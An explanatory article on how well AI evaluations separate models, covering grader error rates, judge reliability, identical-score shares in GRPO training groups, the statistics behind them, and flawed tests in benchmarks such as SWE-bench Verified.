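# Discriminative power of AI evaluations: when identical scores reflect a weak grader

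## What does it mean for an evaluation to separate models?

An AI evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and scores its answers. People use the scores to choose between models, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to train models to give better answers. Each use depends on the evaluation's discriminative power, its ability to give different scores to models or answers that differ in quality.

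Suppose two models both score 95% on a mathematics test that only compares their final numbers with an answer key. A mathematician then reads the written solutions and finds that one model gives complete arguments, while the other often jumps from a guess to the right number. The models are level on final numbers, but they differ in the quality of their written arguments, which the test didn't measure.

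In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took competition problems with known final answers and had expert judges read the solutions that reached those answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

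Whether such a tie matters depends on how the answers will be used. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a case in which a human's code and an AI agent's code both pass the tests for a task, but a later change works only when it builds on the human version. Across the study, success on the follow-up task fell more often after agent code, with gaps of up to 13.1%. The tie is acceptable to someone who will run the code once and delete it, but it leaves out a difference that matters to someone who has to maintain the code for years.

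### The parts of an evaluation

An item is one question or task. A response is one answer a model gives to it, and a grader is whatever turns the response into a score. Many graders work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. People who train models call the item a prompt, the response a rollout and the grader a verifier.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a set of research-level mathematics problems, includes a question that asks for a closed formula for the number of "stable graphs" with three edges, for every genus g from 2 upwards. (The genus is a whole number attached to such a graph.) Follow-up questions ask for the values at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. A program checks these three numbers, and the mathematician who wrote the problem grades the main solution from 0 to 3. One model submitted a closed formula and received 3. Another submitted a formula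 that still needs a sum from 1 to g, and received 2. A correct sum produces the same three numbers as a correct closed formula, so a checker that compares only the numbers can't distinguish the two solutions. On the 40 questions that have both kinds of grade, the correlation between them was 0.51, which makes the automatic score a fair guide to the mathematician's grade but a poor replacement for it.

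A grader can be a program, a model or a person. Programs such as answer checkers and test suites compare a response with a key, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists their strengths as speed, low cost and reproducibility, and their main weakness as brittleness when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A model acting as the grader, usually with a rubric, can handle free-form answers, but it costs more, its verdicts can vary from run to run, and someone has to check them against human experts' judgments.

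The third kind of grader is a person, the usual standard for checking the other two, but experts also disagree. In a small check by Schmitt and colleagues, two graders gave the same score on the four-step scale 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues asked only whether a proof was correct, and their judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. Coarser grading makes agreement easier but records fewer differences.

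### Discrimination, reliability and validity

Discriminative power is separate from reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality the test's designers set out to measure.

A grader that returns "pass" for every response is perfectly reliable, since it always gives the same response the same grade, but it cannot separate any models. A grader that tosses a coin produces varied scores, but the differences are unrelated to quality. An evaluation therefore needs variation in its scores to separate models, though variation alone does not prove that it does.

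A grader that gives more points to longer responses separates models sharply and consistently, but on the wrong quality. Length is the textbook example, though it may be going out of date. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), though they used a single set of instructions for comparing pairs of answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined how scores on 56 benchmarks vary together and found a subtler case. Accuracy on BBQ, a question set designed to detect social bias, fits better as a measure of reasoning, so a gap between two models on that score may be real and still be weak evidence of a difference in bias.

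Real judges can have high reliability and low validity. A judge choosing the better of two responses should make the same choice when their order is swapped. One that always picked the first response would still give identical verdicts each time it saw the same pair in the same order. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this bias in Qwen 3 8B, which picked the response in one of the two positions in about 69% of its comparisons. It scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, the highest in the study, but its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively right answers, was the third lowest of the 21 judges. The study ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most randomness from a model's output and so partly accounts for the high repeatability.

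The same study shows two tests with unequal discriminative power. It measured each judge by Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the reference labels corrected for chance (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chatbot answers, three successive OpenAI models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench the same three scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Someone who saw only the MT-Bench scores would conclude that two generations of development had made little or no difference. Part of the contrast may arise because the MT-Bench labels record preference, while the JudgeBench labels record correctness.

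Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ask how to read a small gap between a leading model and a much smaller one: are the models alike, or is the benchmark blunt? They propose a discriminability score:

DS = (σ / s̄) × √p

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores on the benchmark, s̄ is their mean, and p is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points. Over 11 models, the formula gives 0.74 for the competition problems of AIME 2024 and 0.16 for the easier MATH-500. Because it divides by the mean, the formula favours hard tests. It gives 0.31 for IFBench, a test of instruction following, which is about twice the value for MATH-500, although the models' scores ranged only from 11% to 32% on IFBench and from 49% to 87% on MATH-500. No formula of this kind can show that a test separates models on the right quality.

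### Why scores come out identical

Identical scores have six common causes, and more than one can be at work in the same set of results.

The responses may be equally good, at least for the purpose of the test. Some evaluations build this judgement into their scoring. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares correct proofs for conciseness by asking a model to shorten each one as far as the logic allows, then dividing the original word count by the shortened one. Two proofs tie if their ratios differ by 10% or less, because Petrov and colleagues regard small differences in wording as harmless.

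The items may be too easy or too hard. Scores then cluster at the ceiling or floor of the scale, and even a perfect grader cannot separate the models. Scores at the floor deserve some suspicion because, in Anthropic's experience, a task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is usually broken.

Responses can also be nearly identical, which is common when they all come from one model. Petrov and colleagues measure this by sampling four solutions to a problem, sorting the correct ones by proof technique, and computing the entropy H = −Σ P log P, where P is the share that uses each technique. H is 0 if all four solutions are correct and use the same technique, and reaches its maximum of log 4 if they are correct and each uses a different one. When H is near 0, a grader has few differences to detect.

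A scale with too few steps merges responses that a finer scale would separate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked large language models (LLMs) to check proofs. Accuracy on the full task ranged from the low 20s to the low 90s in percent. On a version that needed only a yes or no, the top seven models were nearly perfect, and GPT-4o, one of the weakest, rose from 23% to 51%. A longer scale helps only if the grader uses it, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that a judge with a five-point scale may in effect use three values. Rounding can also hide differences. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that a judge model assigns a probability to each possible score, but evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. If one response has a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, and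 another has 60% and 40%, both receive a 4, although their expected scores are 3.9 and 3.6.

A grader may be too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gave 12 judge models pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of cases and tied the two in another 42.5%. The cause can lie entirely in the grader. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges scored most solutions near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges spread the same solutions across the scale.

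Strict graders can produce the same effect at the low end of the scale. OpenAI describes a coding task whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. But severity alone does not create ties. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had judge models mark 977 exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above those of human markers to 189 below. A judge that took 189 points off every essay would preserve the order of the essays and the gaps between them. Differences are lost when the shift pushes scores against the end of the scale, or when the grader compresses them into a narrow range.

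Finally, the grader or the software around it may be broken and return a default value. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the scoring program could not read 30 of a judge's 210 outputs, including every output for two of the questions. If the program had recorded each unreadable output as a rejection, all responses to those two questions would have tied regardless of their content. Defaults can also enter before grading begins, as in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), where some problems count as 0 because the query to the model failed at least three times. The paper marks the affected scores. Without these marks, readers could not tell a failed query from a worthless proof.

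### Many models, or one model many times

Identical scores occur in two settings. One is a benchmark, which compares many models on the same items. If every model gets the same score on an item, that item adds the same amount to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In the other setting, one model answers the same prompt several times, and the grader has to tell which response is better. This happens in training, and also when a developer samples several answers to keep the best. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this kind of selection with o4-mini, which wrote eight proofs per problem and then judged them itself. Standard selection methods, such as marking each proof right or wrong and taking any that passed, raised accuracy from 26% to 36%. A tournament of head-to-head comparisons raised it to 47%. Every method chose from the same proofs, so the extra gain came from telling them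 apart better.

An evaluation can separate two models but fail to separate responses from the same model. If a strong model solves an item on every attempt and a weak model never does, the item separates the two models perfectly, but eight responses from the strong model all receive the same score.

If a task has a clear success criterion and every response meets it, identical scores mean the task is solved. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% so that a drop signals that a model has lost an ability. Once a model has mastered a capability evaluation, it can be reused as a regression evaluation.

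An evaluation that stops separating models no longer helps a tester who wants to know whether the next model is better. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-attempt coding tasks and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Benchmark researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer tell the leading models apart, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that this can happen when scores are well below 100%. The problem is more immediate for a trainer, because methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) reward each response relative to the others for the same prompt. If eight responses get equal scores, the method has no basis for favouring any of them, whether all eight were excellent or the grader missed the difference.

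## What does the share of prompts with identical scores measure?

The identical-score share is the percentage of prompts on which all of a model's responses get the same score. To measure it, a tester samples G responses to each prompt, grades them, and counts the prompts where the highest and lowest scores are equal. The responses to such a prompt form a zero-variance group. Developers track the share during training because GRPO and similar methods learn from score differences within a group. The share is an unreliable test of the grader because it also depends on the prompts, the model and the sampling method, and because some very bad graders produce a very low share.

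### The formula for pass/fail grading

Suppose a grader marks each response as a pass or a fail, and each response to a given prompt has the same chance p of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all G responses pass is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. The scores agree only in these two cases, so the chances add up:

P(all G scores agree) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

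For eight responses and p = 0.5, the chance of a tie is 2 × 0.5^8, or 0.8%. At p = 0.9 it is 43%, and at p = 0.99 it is 92%. The formula is symmetrical in p and 1 − p, so a prompt that the model passes only 1% of the time also produces a tie in 92% of groups.

| Pass rate on the prompt | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
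| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% |

In the formula, p is the rate at which the grader passes responses. This differs from the rate of correct answers unless the grader's mistakes cancel out.

### Why the average pass rate does not settle the share

The expected share for a set of prompts is the average of the formula over that set. Two sets with the same average pass rate can therefore have very different shares. If every prompt has p = 0.5, the expected share with eight responses per prompt is 0.8%. If half the prompts have p = 0.02 and half have p = 0.98, the average pass rate is still 0.5, but the expected share is about 85%.

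Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that mixed difficulty can only raise the share. The formula is a convex function of p, lowest at 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, its average over several values of p is never less than its value at their average. With two responses per prompt, the difference is exactly twice the variance of the pass rates.

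Pass rates can vary widely between prompts in a real set. When Nie and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it never passed 57.5% of the prompts and always passed 22.5%. The average pass rate was 0.325. With two responses per prompt, the formula gives an expected share of ties of 56% if every prompt has that average rate, and 90% if each prompt's own rate is used. In a training run with four responses per prompt, all four received the same score in 69.25% of 800 groups. The expected share would have been 32% if every prompt had a pass rate of 25%, roughly the model's accuracy before training.

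In that run, 54.75% of the groups failed completely and 14.5% passed completely. The share of prompts with identical scores adds these together, although the prompts that failed may be too hard for the model and those that passed may be too easy. Reporting the two percentages separately is more informative.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to a much larger collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, which records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. For groups of eight attempts, the formula gives a share of 44%, and drawing eight of the recorded attempts at random gives 43%.

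The small difference arises because a pass rate estimated from 64 attempts varies by chance, and this extra spread inflates the formula's result just as real differences in difficulty do. The effect is larger at G = 64, where the formula gives 17% but the 64 recorded attempts had identical scores on only 11.2% of the problems. A tester with few attempts per prompt will get a more trustworthy figure by counting tied groups than by putting estimated pass rates into the formula.

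### Group size, temperature and the scoring scale

The share of prompts with identical scores falls as group size grows, even when the model, prompts and grader stay the same. On Bay and Yearick's problems, the formula gives 59% for four responses, 44% for eight, 32% for sixteen and 23% for thirty-two. Bay and Yearick treat the 11.2% of problems that the model solved in all 64 attempts or in none as tied at every group size. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

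*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a very large model, describes the same effect in practice. Taking more samples per prompt cut the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%. After further changes, including changes to the rewards, about 5% of groups still tied. That is far below the 69% in Nie and colleagues' run, but the gap doesn't establish that the grader was far better, because the two projects differed in their models, prompts, rewards and sampling, and any of these could account for much of it.

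Sampling temperature also affects the share of prompts with identical scores. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same response every time, so almost every group of responses ties. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, a 2025 paper, sampled 64 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Higher temperatures lowered the pass rate on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. Both changes move pass rates away from 0 and 1, which makes ties less likely. For example, if the pass rate on an easy problem falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the chance that eight responses all get the same score drops from 66% to 27%.

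Too much randomness can also lead to identical scores. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a very high temperature can produce more groups with only wrong answers, while a low one produces responses that are very similar or all correct. The best temperature for one model may do little for another. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO training removed most of the model's sensitivity to temperature.

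Training can change the share even at a fixed group size. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for groups of three responses to questions from MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, with several rewards for each response. All three responses had identical rewards in 54.6% of groups from the base model and 89.2% of groups from the same model after GRPO training.

The share also depends on the scoring scale. On a scale with more than two possible scores, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that a response to the prompt gets each score. The chance that all G responses get the same score is then q₁^G + q₂^G + ….

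In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge model that could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. The judge's scores tied for 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied for 16.1%. If the judge had chosen uniformly at random from 20 values, only 5% of pairs would have tied. Most of the ties therefore came from scores that clustered on a few values within each prompt.

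The share of ties also depended on what the judge was asked. Its separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of responses. When Landesberg showed the same judge both responses and asked which was better, it called a tie in only 3.9% of cases.

Graders that output decimals hardly ever produce exact ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 graders of research ideas and finds that language models limited to whole-number ratings often give identical scores to more than 40–60% of pairs. For the paper's own reward models, which output decimals, the share is about 1% or less. Scores of 7.31 and 7.32 don't count as a tie, but the difference between them may mean nothing. *IdeaReward* therefore also counts near-ties, where scores converted to a common scale differ by less than 0.1. Near-ties stay below 8% for its own models.

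### Counting tied pairs

A group of responses can contain few useful differences even when its scores are not all equal. The tied-pair rate is the share of response pairs in each group with equal scores, averaged over the groups. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight responses in which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal scores make 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54%. The identical-score share counts this group as a success because its scores are not all equal, although the grader has failed to rank the six best responses.

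The same pattern appears in real data. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to grade another model's answers to medical questions against a rubric during training. All eight answers tied in only 8.4% of groups, but 38.0% of pairs tied.

Under pass/fail grading, a tester can compare tied-pair rates from groups of different sizes, such as four and sixteen, because the expected rate for a prompt is p² + (1 − p)², which does not depend on the group size G. Larger groups only make the estimate more precise. The rate still depends on the prompts, the temperature, the model and the scale. Under pass/fail grading, its expected value is never below 50%.

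The share of prompts with identical scores can also change sharply with how a grader receives its instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared a judge that assessed each rubric criterion in a separate call with one that assessed the whole rubric in a single call. On science questions, with the same pair of models, the tied-pair rate was 26.3% with separate calls and 63.6% with a single call, and the share of complete ties was 2.6% and 33.8%, respectively. These figures come from separate training runs, so the responses differed too.

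In the same study, rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied pairs than giving true/false verdicts in all eight comparisons, but it did not consistently make the judge more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, measured accuracy fell in all four settings. The two accuracy measures differ slightly, however, because the one for ratings gives partial credit.

Some ties are correct, because a grader should give identical outputs the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examines judges for table recognition, the task of turning an image of a table into structured text, and sets aside thousands of pairs whose outputs were identical byte for byte. The judge gave the same score to both outputs in 49.1% of the remaining pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on the other. Some of those pairs may have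 differed only trivially, but the judge also tied 42.2% and 23.6%, respectively, of the pairs whose scores on TEDS, a standard measure of similarity to the correct table, differed by more than 0.05.

The same paper corrects one of its earlier statistics, which was the number of scores minus the number of distinct values, divided by the number of scores. This measures how coarse the scale is. A thousand scores on a scale from 0 to 10 can have at most 11 distinct values, so the statistic would be at least 98.9% however well the judge separated the responses to each prompt.

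### Grader errors within a group

The formula assumes that the scores within a group are independent once the pass rate on the prompt is fixed. Grader mistakes could break that assumption, because a model's eight responses to a prompt often present the final answer in the same form. If the key has 1/2 and all eight responses give 0.5, an exact-match checker will reject all eight.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clusters in 24,998 groups of eight responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote them at temperature 0.9, in answer to problems from three mathematics collections: MATH, GSM8K and DeepMath-103K. Four rule-based graders then compared the final answers with the key:

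- The strict grader required an exact match.
- The loose grader ignored differences in spacing and some typesetting commands.
- The numeric grader compared values, with a small tolerance.
- The flexible grader also handled fractions, percentages and sets.

The four graders passed between 24.7% and 26.3% of the responses. The strict grader gave every response in a group the same score in 67.0% of groups, and each of the other three did so in 64.8%. If every prompt had the same pass rate, the formula would give a share of 9% to 10%. The observed shares were more than six times as high.

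Xin also measured how far errors clustered within groups. The correlation was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective sample size:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

The errors in the eight verdicts were correlated, so they carried about as much information as errors in 1.7 independent verdicts. The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with a unit in words or a percent sign, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run of 6,500 groups with a compressed version of the larger Qwen2.5-7B gave a correlation of 0.66 and an effective sample size of 1.43 independent verdicts.

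These results do not show that bad grading caused the ties. Xin stresses that differences in difficulty between prompts could produce both the high share and the correlation, even if errors were independent within each prompt. Easy prompts would produce groups with few errors and hard prompts would produce groups with many, so errors would appear to cluster when the groups were pooled. The study does not separate this effect from real dependence between errors. Xin also calculated the correlation from the graders' verdicts and the answer keys, without human labels, so it is hard to tell how many of the counted errors were grading mistakes and how many were wrong answers.

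*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives how much correlation differences in prompt difficulty can create. If attempts are independent within each prompt, the correlation between two attempts at the same prompt, across the whole collection, is the variance of the pass rates divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average pass rate. Suppose a model always fails 54% of the prompts, always solves 11%, and solves each of the rest 43% of the time. With a perfect grader, the average pass rate would be 26%, 65% of groups of eight attempts would have identical scores, and the correlation between passes would be 0.55. The first two figures closely match Xin's data, even though this example has no grading errors. The third figure describes passes rather than errors, but differences between prompts inflate a correlation between errors in the same way.

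Xin's data also give a reason not to judge graders by their shares of prompts with identical scores. Two people labelled 5,556 of the responses, from a sample that deliberately included cases where the graders disagreed. The strict grader matched the human labels on 75.9% of these responses and the loose grader on 89.5%. But their shares over the full collection differed by only about two percentage points, because disputed answers were rare there and most ties came from groups where the graders agreed.

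### A grader that flips a coin

If the coin-tossing grader passes a response on heads, every response has a 0.5 chance of passing, whatever its quality. Eight responses then receive identical scores on only 0.8% of prompts. By this measure, the coin is far better than the answer checker behind Bay and Yearick's 44%. But it can't separate better models from worse ones, because every model scores about 50% over many prompts.

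A low tied-pair rate does little to rule out a grader that scores at random. A coin flip ties half of all pairs, which is the lowest expected rate for any pass/fail grader. Picking a random whole number from 0 to 10 would tie only 9% of pairs, and picking a random decimal would tie almost none.

Random mistakes can also improve an otherwise good grader's share by lowering it. If a model answers each prompt correctly 99% of the time, a perfect grader gives identical scores to 92% of its groups of eight answers, because most groups contain only correct answers. If the grader reverses one verdict in ten at random, the observed pass rate falls to 89.2% and the share drops to 40%. Almost all the extra differences come from correct answers marked as wrong.

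A low share therefore does not show that a grader is good, and a high share does not show that it is bad.

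## How does a weak grader hide a real difference?

A grader that marks responses right or wrong can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Both errors shrink the gap between the scores of a better and a worse model. If each error rate is the same for both models, we can calculate how much the gap shrinks with simple algebra.

### The error model

Let t be a model's true pass rate, the share of its responses that are correct. Let FPR be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and FNR the share of correct responses that it rejects. The grader then passes 1 − FNR of the correct responses and FPR of the wrong ones:

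observed pass rate = (1 − FNR) × t + FPR × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives a straight line:

observed pass rate = FPR + J × t, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The slope J is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes as a checker's net discriminative power. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes right and wrong responses equally often, like a coin flip. If J is negative, the grader passes wrong responses more often than right ones, and the better model gets the lower score.

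For two models with true pass rates t₁ and t₂, the FPR term appears in both observed rates and cancels:

observed gap = J × (t₁ − t₂)

A judge can score one model accurately and still understate the differences between models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with 30% false positives and 10% false negatives, so J = 0.6. This judge would score a model 30% if all its answers were wrong and 90% if they were all right. A model with a true pass rate of 75% would score exactly 75%, but the judge would still shrink the gap between any two models by 40%.

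A grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can also be high when J is low. If 92.5% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything has an accuracy of 92.5% and a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the grader's accuracy on correct responses with that on incorrect ones. This average equals (1 + J)/2, which is 50% for this grader.

### From smaller gaps to larger samples

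*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and reports measured error rates for two graders on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to two imaginary models with true pass rates of 80% and 70%, and adds a perfect grader and a very lenient one.

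| Grader | FPR | FNR | J | Better model | Worse model | Gap (points) | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 | about 290 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 71.7% | 62.7% | 9.0 | about 430 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 73.8% | 68.7% | 5.0 | about 1,270 |
| Very lenient | 90% | 0% | 0.1 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 | about 3,800 |

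The last column shows how many items each model must answer before a standard two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With p₁ and p₂ as the observed pass rates, the usual approximation is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The approximation treats the two models' results as independent. Testing both models on the same items and comparing their results on each one usually requires fewer items.

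A tester with 290 items and a perfect grader has a good chance of seeing which model is better. With the very lenient grader, one model would pass about 284 of the same 290 items and the other about 281, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

J determines the size of the gap but not the number of items needed to detect it. A strict grader that rejects 90% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones also has J = 0.1. It would score the two models at 8% and 7%, and the tester would need about 10,900 items per model to detect the difference. A grader that rejects 45% of correct responses and accepts 45% of wrong ones has the same J, but it would score the models at 53% and 52%, and the tester would need about 39,000 items per model. Random variation in a pass rate is greatest near 50%, so a one-point gap is hardest to detect there.

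A tester who knows both error rates can undo the bias by subtracting FPR from the observed score and dividing by J. This restores the expected size of the gap, but it also divides the random error by J, so a gap that was hidden by noise stays hidden. Uncertainty about the error rates makes the gap even harder to detect. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reports tests with a judge that accepted 95% of correct responses and whose false-positive rate was raised in steps from 5% to 75%. Statistical power fell as the two rates approached each other. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the judge's errors cancelled the benefit of its large sample, and the method did no better than a direct test without the judge.

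### When error rates differ between models

The FPR term cancels only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for both models. Otherwise the formula becomes:

observed gap = (FPR₁ − FPR₂) + J₁t₁ − J₂t₂

The two models in the earlier example have true pass rates of 80% and 70%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct responses from each, but accepts 10% of the better model's wrong responses and about 37% of the worse model's, both models score 74%. The ten-point gap disappears, even though J is 0.8 for the better model and about 0.53 for the worse one. If the grader accepted slightly more of the worse model's wrong responses, the ranking would reverse.

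In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 model responses and compared them with those of judge models. On average, the judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them. This difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. When a model grades a comparison in which it also competes, its grading can therefore mask its own weakness.

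Testers still often assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, because measuring them separately takes a lot of human labour. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimated judges' error rates from the human-labelled outputs of a few models and used them to correct other models' scores. They call equal rates a strong assumption, but their corrected estimates were all within 1.2 percentage points of the human figures. That result comes from one task, feedback on students' Python programs, and six models with human labels.

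A correction of that quality would be good enough for a ten-point gap but would help little with a one-point gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better. It recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval.

### Answer checkers and unusual formats

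Answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58%. Even if a checker accepted no wrong answers, a ten-point gap between two models in science would shrink to between 3.5 and 5.8 points. Gupta and Joshi cite another audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

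In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, to find which formats cause checkers to reject correct answers. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a mistake, with no labeling needed. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs they both judged.

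For the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. Difficult mathematical notation caused few failures. Adding a full stop after an expression could turn an acceptance into a rejection. These percentages do not carry over directly to benchmark scores, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions that Xin tested. Still, two equally able models could get different scores if one habitually ends its answers with a full stop.

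One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers in a predictable pattern. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the correct answer, so the margin grows with the size of that answer. When the correct answer was below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged. If the correct answer is 10,000, a model that answers 10,001 gets the same score as a model that answers correctly.

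### Test suites that accept wrong programs

A program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, about 80-fold, and pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.

Longer test suites can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar comparison on MBPP, another set of Python problems, where the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. The fall in pass rates after adding tests is therefore an upper limit on the old tests' false positives.

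A program that checks responses is more lenient when it checks less of the task. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong responses that different graders caught. Public tests for code caught 82–91%. Constraint checks for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, caught only 35–56%, so roughly half of the wrong solutions passed.

### Tests that reject correct programs

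Test suites can also be too strict, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. This benchmark contains 500 tasks from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model sees the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the ones they considered unfair.

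OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it in February 2026. The first is the tests. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded specific details of implementation that the description did not require.
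- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description did not mention. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical routine. The description covered one fault and the tests covered all three, so models that did exactly what the description asked failed.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that were hard for o3, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) were flawed. If no solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so in that case a better model could beat it by at most 2.7 points.

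The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination makes the strict tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original code can supply details that the description leaves out. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" without saying so clearly, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning the software release that introduced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On such tasks, a model that remembers the project better has a lower false-negative rate, so a difference in score may have little to do with programming ability.

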